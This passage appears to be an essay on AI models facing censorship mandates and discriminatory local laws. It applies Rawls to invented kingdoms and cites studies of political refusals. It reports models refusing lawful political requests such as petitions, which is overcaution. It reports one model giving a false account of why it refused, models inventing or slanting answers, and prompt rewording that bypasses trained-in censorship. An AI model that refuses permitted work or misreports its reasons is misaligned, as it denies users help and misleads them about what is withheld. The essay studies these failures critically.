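Suppose an employer asks a model to write a job notice for a warehouse supervisor that excludes women, because he thinks they could not lift the boxes. The law allows the exclusion but does not require it. The model can write a notice that gives the weight of the boxes and invites applications from anyone who can lift them, then tell him why it left out the restriction. Rawls's list of human rights would not require this, because it omits the article on work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the whole Declaration is a better standard for a developer's own conduct, and it covers both work and discrimination by sex.

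If the law forbids women to work the night shift, a job notice open to everyone would invite them to apply for a job they cannot get. The model can write that the law restricts the job to men, without suggesting that women are unsuitable for it. It should still refuse to screen out women's applications.

Liberal countries also allow some jobs to be reserved for men, such as the Catholic priesthood, so the model should find out what the job is before it refuses or lectures the user about discrimination.

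### Checking answers across languages

How far models currently lean toward liberal or local norms is an empirical question, and the Western leanings reported in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggest that defaulting to liberal norms is the more likely mistake. But comparing general values cannot show whether a model tells a 26-year-old woman about the judge.

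A developer could test this by giving its model the four requests in several languages, with and without naming the country. Local lawyers could check whether the answers describe the law correctly and mention every legal option. Women and members of religious minorities who have dealt with these laws could check whether the answers warn about the real dangers.

The developer should also change one thing at a time when testing the model. If a woman in Amman asks about her passport first in English and then in Arabic, the law and her options are the same. If the model tells her in Arabic to obey her father but explains in English how to apply to a court, it is giving her less help because of the language she used.

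## Local censorship mandates and the right to dissent

A model may also tell a user less than it could because of a censorship mandate, which is a law or official demand that its developer make it withhold or alter certain content. Liberal countries issue such mandates too, for example against images of child abuse, so a mandate does not by itself show that a society is not decent. Much depends on how the mandate affects people who want to object.

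### A test based on the duty to reply

In a decent society, the government must answer members' objections on the merits, but censorship can interrupt this process at any point. Someone has to notice a problem, learn enough to describe it, and persuade the body that represents her group to raise it with the government. After officials answer, she has to hear what they said so that she can protest again if she is not satisfied.

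Suppose Merova, the imaginary kingdom with the honest ministers, has a dry summer, and the crown orders chatbots not to reveal how much grain is left in the reserve. It publishes the order, explains that rumors of a shortage caused hoarding in the last drought, and promises to lift the order after the harvest. Grain traders complain that they cannot set fair prices without the figure, so the ministry shows it to their representatives in confidence. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the reserve learns that the order prevents an answer.

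Tolmer's ministers lie about the royal orchards, and its government sends the developer a private letter asking that the chatbot not mention them when people ask about water. When a herder asks why his well is dry, the chatbot tells him about the rainfall. He cannot object to the orchards or the letter because he does not know about either.

A decent society could issue Merova's order but not Tolmer's letter. A mandate passes the test if the government publishes it, gives reasons that take account of everyone's fundamental interests, and lets people object and get an answer. A mandate therefore may not forbid discussion of itself. If Merova had also banned chatbots from mentioning the order, the traders might not have known whom to ask.

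A demand that a model praise the rulers would violate the right to dissent even if the government published the demand. A herder using the model would read that the crown shares the water fairly and that his neighbors are content, and might decide that he had no reason to complain. If he complained anyway and the ministry lied to him, the model he used to check the ministry's answer would repeat the lie.

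### Whether the test asks too much

A censor in Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined Muslim society, could object that Rawls never required free expression. His list of human rights omits it, and he permits dissent only within the society's common good idea of justice. On this view, Kazanistan may ban people from publishing the case for a secular state and need not explain the ban to anyone.

The censor is right about the list, and the test does not assume a general right to publish. Under it, Kazanistan could forbid models to write leaflets against the established religion, as long as the rule was public and people could challenge it. But in a note to his Introduction, Rawls says that citizens of a decent society have a right to "a substantial role" in political decisions, for example through their groups. In §9.1 he adds that officials' sincere belief in their law must include "respect for the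 possibility of dissent". An official who secretly deletes criticism before anyone can read it does not meet that requirement.

The limit on dissent also seems to concern what dissenters argue for, and reporting how officials behave is not an argument against a society's idea of justice. Someone who reveals that Tolmer's orchards take half the water gives evidence that its ministers have ignored the common good.

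Vague rules are a bigger problem for the test because they give officials the discretion that Shang warned about. A published ban on "harming unity" doesn't specify which questions it covers, so officials can apply it to any critic. A rule should pass the test only if a user could tell beforehand whether her question breaks it.

A developer may refuse to carry out even a mandate that passes the test, because the test shows only what a decent society could demand. The developer's own conduct should follow the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects everyone's freedom to seek and receive information. If the developer complies with a mandate, it should withhold as little as the law allows.

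### Refusing, slanting and reporting

Suppose a country forbids chatbots to give arguments against conscription, and a student asks one for them. The chatbot could tell her that the law prevents it from answering. She would then know what had been withheld and on whose orders, and could look elsewhere or complain about the law.

If the model refuses to help without explaining why, a user does not know whether the reason is the law, the company's caution or a technical fault. But she knows she has no answer, so she can still look elsewhere. If the model gives her three arguments for conscription and none against, she may think she has heard the whole debate and stop looking.

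A developer that reports a user to the ministry exposes her to punishment for asking, which is different in kind from withholding an answer. Reporting also affects people who never used the chatbot, because thousands may decide not to ask after one arrest.

The duty to reply remains intact only if the AI refuses and tells the user that it is refusing. OpenAI promises to notify ChatGPT users when it omits content because of legal requirements. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends that developers also tell users about informal government pressure. Under that recommendation, the herder would have learned about Tolmer's letter.

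In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for hard censorship (refusing to answer) and soft censorship (omitting or downplaying important facts). They asked the models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly suited to the developer's home audience, but a model rarely combined the two kinds.

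### Laws on AI content and blocks of chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to make their services more transparent, but also restrict what models may write. Models must uphold "core socialist values" and may not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine social stability (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). Companies must screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

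A draft of these rules would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This still covers many services. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered with the regulator by November 2025. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and Pan and Xu describe a 2025 campaign in which it had companies strengthen their filters.

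On April 10, 2026, China adopted new rules for chatbots that imitate people, effective July 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. The state newspaper China Daily reports that the rules ban content that harms national security, national interests or "national honor".

China publishes these rules and gives reasons for them, but they still fail the test. A user cannot tell which questions touch on national honor. Someone who objected that one party should not decide what harms the nation could also be charged with subversion, so the rules can be used against their critics.

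Russia's first comprehensive law on large AI models took effect on September 1, 2026. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that the law works mainly by offering benefits. Qualifying developers get state support, a say in AI policy and possibly protected markets. In return, they must meet requirements on Russian ownership and data storage, and their models must conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The four companies that lead Russian AI development all depend on the state for licenses, contracts and goodwill.

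A condition like this is harder to object to than a ban. A company that wants state support has a reason to remove anything that might offend an official, and its users will have no list of what was removed. Russia held a public consultation in the spring, but on a much broader draft than the bill that replaced it in June.

Other parts of the law raise fewer problems. It requires large platforms to let users label AI-generated content, according to ComNews' *Лоббизм в США vs закон в России* (2026). Russia also decided against banning foreign models outright. In *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026), Izvestia reports that foreign models already used in sensitive fields may stay until 2032 if they process their data in Russia.

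Other governments can rely on older speech laws. The Oversight Board chose Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey for its study, along with China, because all five actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Thailand punishes insults to its king. Major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tell their users to obey local law, so someone in Bangkok who uses a model to write a leaflet against the king may break the company's terms as well as the law.

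A government can also block a chatbot altogether. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu, months before it issued its rules on generative AI. Not every block is censorship. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) covers a block on government computers for security reasons, which still lets officials ask ChatGPT about their government at home.

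### Measuring political censorship

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek refusing about 36% of the time. The five non-Chinese models refused less than 3% of the time.

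The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

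*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics and found facts in its written reasoning that were missing from its answers, so ignorance does not explain all such omissions.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tests the duty to reply more directly. It uses 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each request has three versions, differing only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often ten models refused when asked in English.

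| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed to officially approved channels. A petition is one of the most ordinary ways to object to a policy, so this refusal obstructs consultation more directly than refusing to discuss history does.

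The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the requests were pro-government. They refused 54% of requests to organize support for the government and 24% of requests to praise it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could lead people to organize.

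The models allowed less criticism than those censors did. They refused 42% of requests for criticism of a government that did not involve organizing anyone. Yet three of the models, when asked only to classify such requests, correctly labeled them harmless in this respect 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers lose information when a model refuses to write criticism, because complaints show them where officials have failed. But a ruler who tolerates complaints only to monitor discontent is not consulting anyone in Rawls's sense.

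Counting refusals can miss many evasive answers. In Chinese, the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images. Refusals can also have causes unrelated to any mandate. In *Model Audit*, a comparison of newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Models in the comparison often cited a policy of not interfering in other countries' politics.

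The Oversight Board found that models from several companies were more reluctant to criticize governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 it asked ten models about leaders and institutions in ten places, and collected 13,524 answers. The models refused 34% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about the five restrictive governments, but only 14% of those about the five permissive ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive governments and 16% about the permissive ones, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused.

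All these requests came from Australia, where no such law applied. The explanations were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not make protest materials about any political figure "regardless of country", yet it made all five flyers requested about President Trump and all five about King Charles III. A false explanation like this is worse than none, because it leads the user to believe that the model treats every leader alike.

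A developer can reproduce a government's censorship without receiving a demand from it. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Training data may be part of the reason. Pan and Xu note that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data and affect what models write. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Developers should therefore test for this kind of censorship before adapting a model to a country.

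### Four mandates

Each of these mandates has a version that a decent society could issue and another that it could not:

| Mandate | Could pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| No blasphemy | A ban on mocking sacred figures | A ban on explaining other beliefs |
| No content about homosexuality | A ban on sexually explicit material | A ban on mentioning the subject |
| No criticism of the ruler | A ban on obscene insults to the royal family | A ban on criticizing the ruler's decisions |
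| Identify users who ask | A court order about one suspect in a violent crime | A list of everyone who asked about a subject |

Merova could reasonably ask chatbots not to write jokes about its prophets. Such a rule would matter a great deal to many believers and burden other people little. But one religion often considers another's teachings blasphemous. If a model could not explain the Trinity to a Christian in a Muslim country because the doctrine contradicts Islam, the ban would restrict his religion, not just impolite speech. Kazanistan's rulers hold that only God may punish wrong belief, which fits a rule against insults much better than a rule against doubt.

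A model should also help people accused of blasphemy understand the charge and help anyone who wants to petition against the law. Either task may require quoting the offending words, so a ban on quoting them would need an exception for legal help.

A gay man can't object to a ban on mentioning homosexuality without mentioning it, so the ban also prevents objections to the ban itself. He may also have nobody to speak for him, since a government that bans the subject is unlikely to have created a body to represent gay people. Even a narrower ban on "promotion" could prevent dissent if officials counted any argument for changing the law as promotion.

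He may need to know what the penalty is, how to deal with a blackmailer, or where to get an HIV test. A model should answer these questions in any country. Where the law requires an omission, the model should word the notice carefully, because a relative might read it on his phone. The notice can mention a restriction in local law without repeating his question.

A ban on criticizing the ruler comes closest to forbidding consultation, because officials must justify the rulers' decisions when asked, and people who ask will usually have a criticism to make. A decent monarchy therefore could not forbid a model from helping a farmer write that the king's new tax will ruin him. It could still ban obscene drawings of the king's family, and it might also ban calls to abolish the crown if these fall outside its common good idea of justice.

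A model can warn the farmer that officials sometimes treat such letters as insults. The Oversight Board found that when models advised against protesting under restrictive governments, they often cited the risks to the user. Warning someone in Bangkok about those risks is useful, but they are a poor reason to refuse when someone in Sydney asks for a flyer.

Someone who asks a question has not yet decided whether to dissent. This weakens one defense a government might give for demanding users' names, which is that consultation is public and honest dissenters sign their petitions. The person asking may be checking a rumor that turns out to be false. If she has to risk her job to find out, she will probably never reach an objection that officials could answer. The demand also threatens her right to privacy, and if police arrest her for asking, they violate her right against arbitrary arrest.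 Rawls counts both as human rights proper, so a society that made a practice of such arrests would not be decent even if it published the rule.

A developer should refuse to hand over such a list wherever it operates, which is easier if it has not stored the questions.

### Whether compliance keeps useful access open

Google once defended its censored search engine in China by arguing that an incomplete service was better for users than none. The argument has some force for AI. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who want a chatbot to make them more productive and have no interest in politically sensitive questions. If a model openly declines to write jokes about the prophets, a nurse in Merova who uses it to check drug doses loses little. Her patients would lose much more if the developer left.

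This defense justifies refusing to answer, and saying so, when the mandate is narrow. It does not justify slanted answers, because a student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist gains only false information. Better advice on drug doses also cannot justify giving the ministry a list of users, because the people who benefit from the advice are not the ones who go to prison.

The argument also depends on what users would have if the developer left. In China they could turn to domestic models, which would still help with drug doses but might invent answers about politics. An open refusal from a foreign model would be better than an invented answer. But a government that wants invented answers may also forbid the model from saying that it is refusing. A developer that can neither answer nor admit that it is withholding an answer should keep out of the subject, for example by offering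 the clinic a medical tool instead of a general chatbot.

Compliance in one country can reduce access in others. Social media companies often hide a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A developer can likewise apply a filter only in that country, but if it trains the restriction into the model, users everywhere may get the same refusal. Complying so that the nurse has access could then deny help to an exile in London who wants to write a leaflet.

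### Models that anyone can download

A censorship mandate is easier to enforce on a company than on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If the developer restricts only its own online service, anyone who downloads the model avoids the restriction. But training can build the restriction into the model itself, so that downloaded copies have it too. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that DeepSeek's R1 censored political questions in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its output did the same.

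These restrictions are not very robust. *R1dacted* (2025), which collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored, found that the censorship passed only imperfectly to the smaller models and that a simple change to the prompt got around most of it. Liu and colleagues used an automated search that reworded refused requests up to 64 times, and got the Chinese models to answer 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused.

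The political scientist Margaret Roberts argued in 2018 that censorship can work by making information tedious to get, even if determined people still find it. Few people would reword a question 64 times to get an answer. A journalist in Tolmer may run an uncensored model on her laptop, but most herders use whatever came with their phones. Downloadable models therefore weaken a censorship mandate most for people who already suspect that something is missing.

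Models that people can download and run on their own computers also protect users from one of the four mandates, the demand to identify them, better than a company's promise could. The developer cannot identify people whose questions it never receives, although the police can still search their computers. But a ministry can download the same model, train it to praise the crown and remove every notice, all without the developer's help.

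If the herder in Tolmer learned about the orchards from a model on his own phone, the royal letter would have failed. But he would still need an assembly that could raise the matter and ministers who would answer him honestly, and Tolmer has neither.
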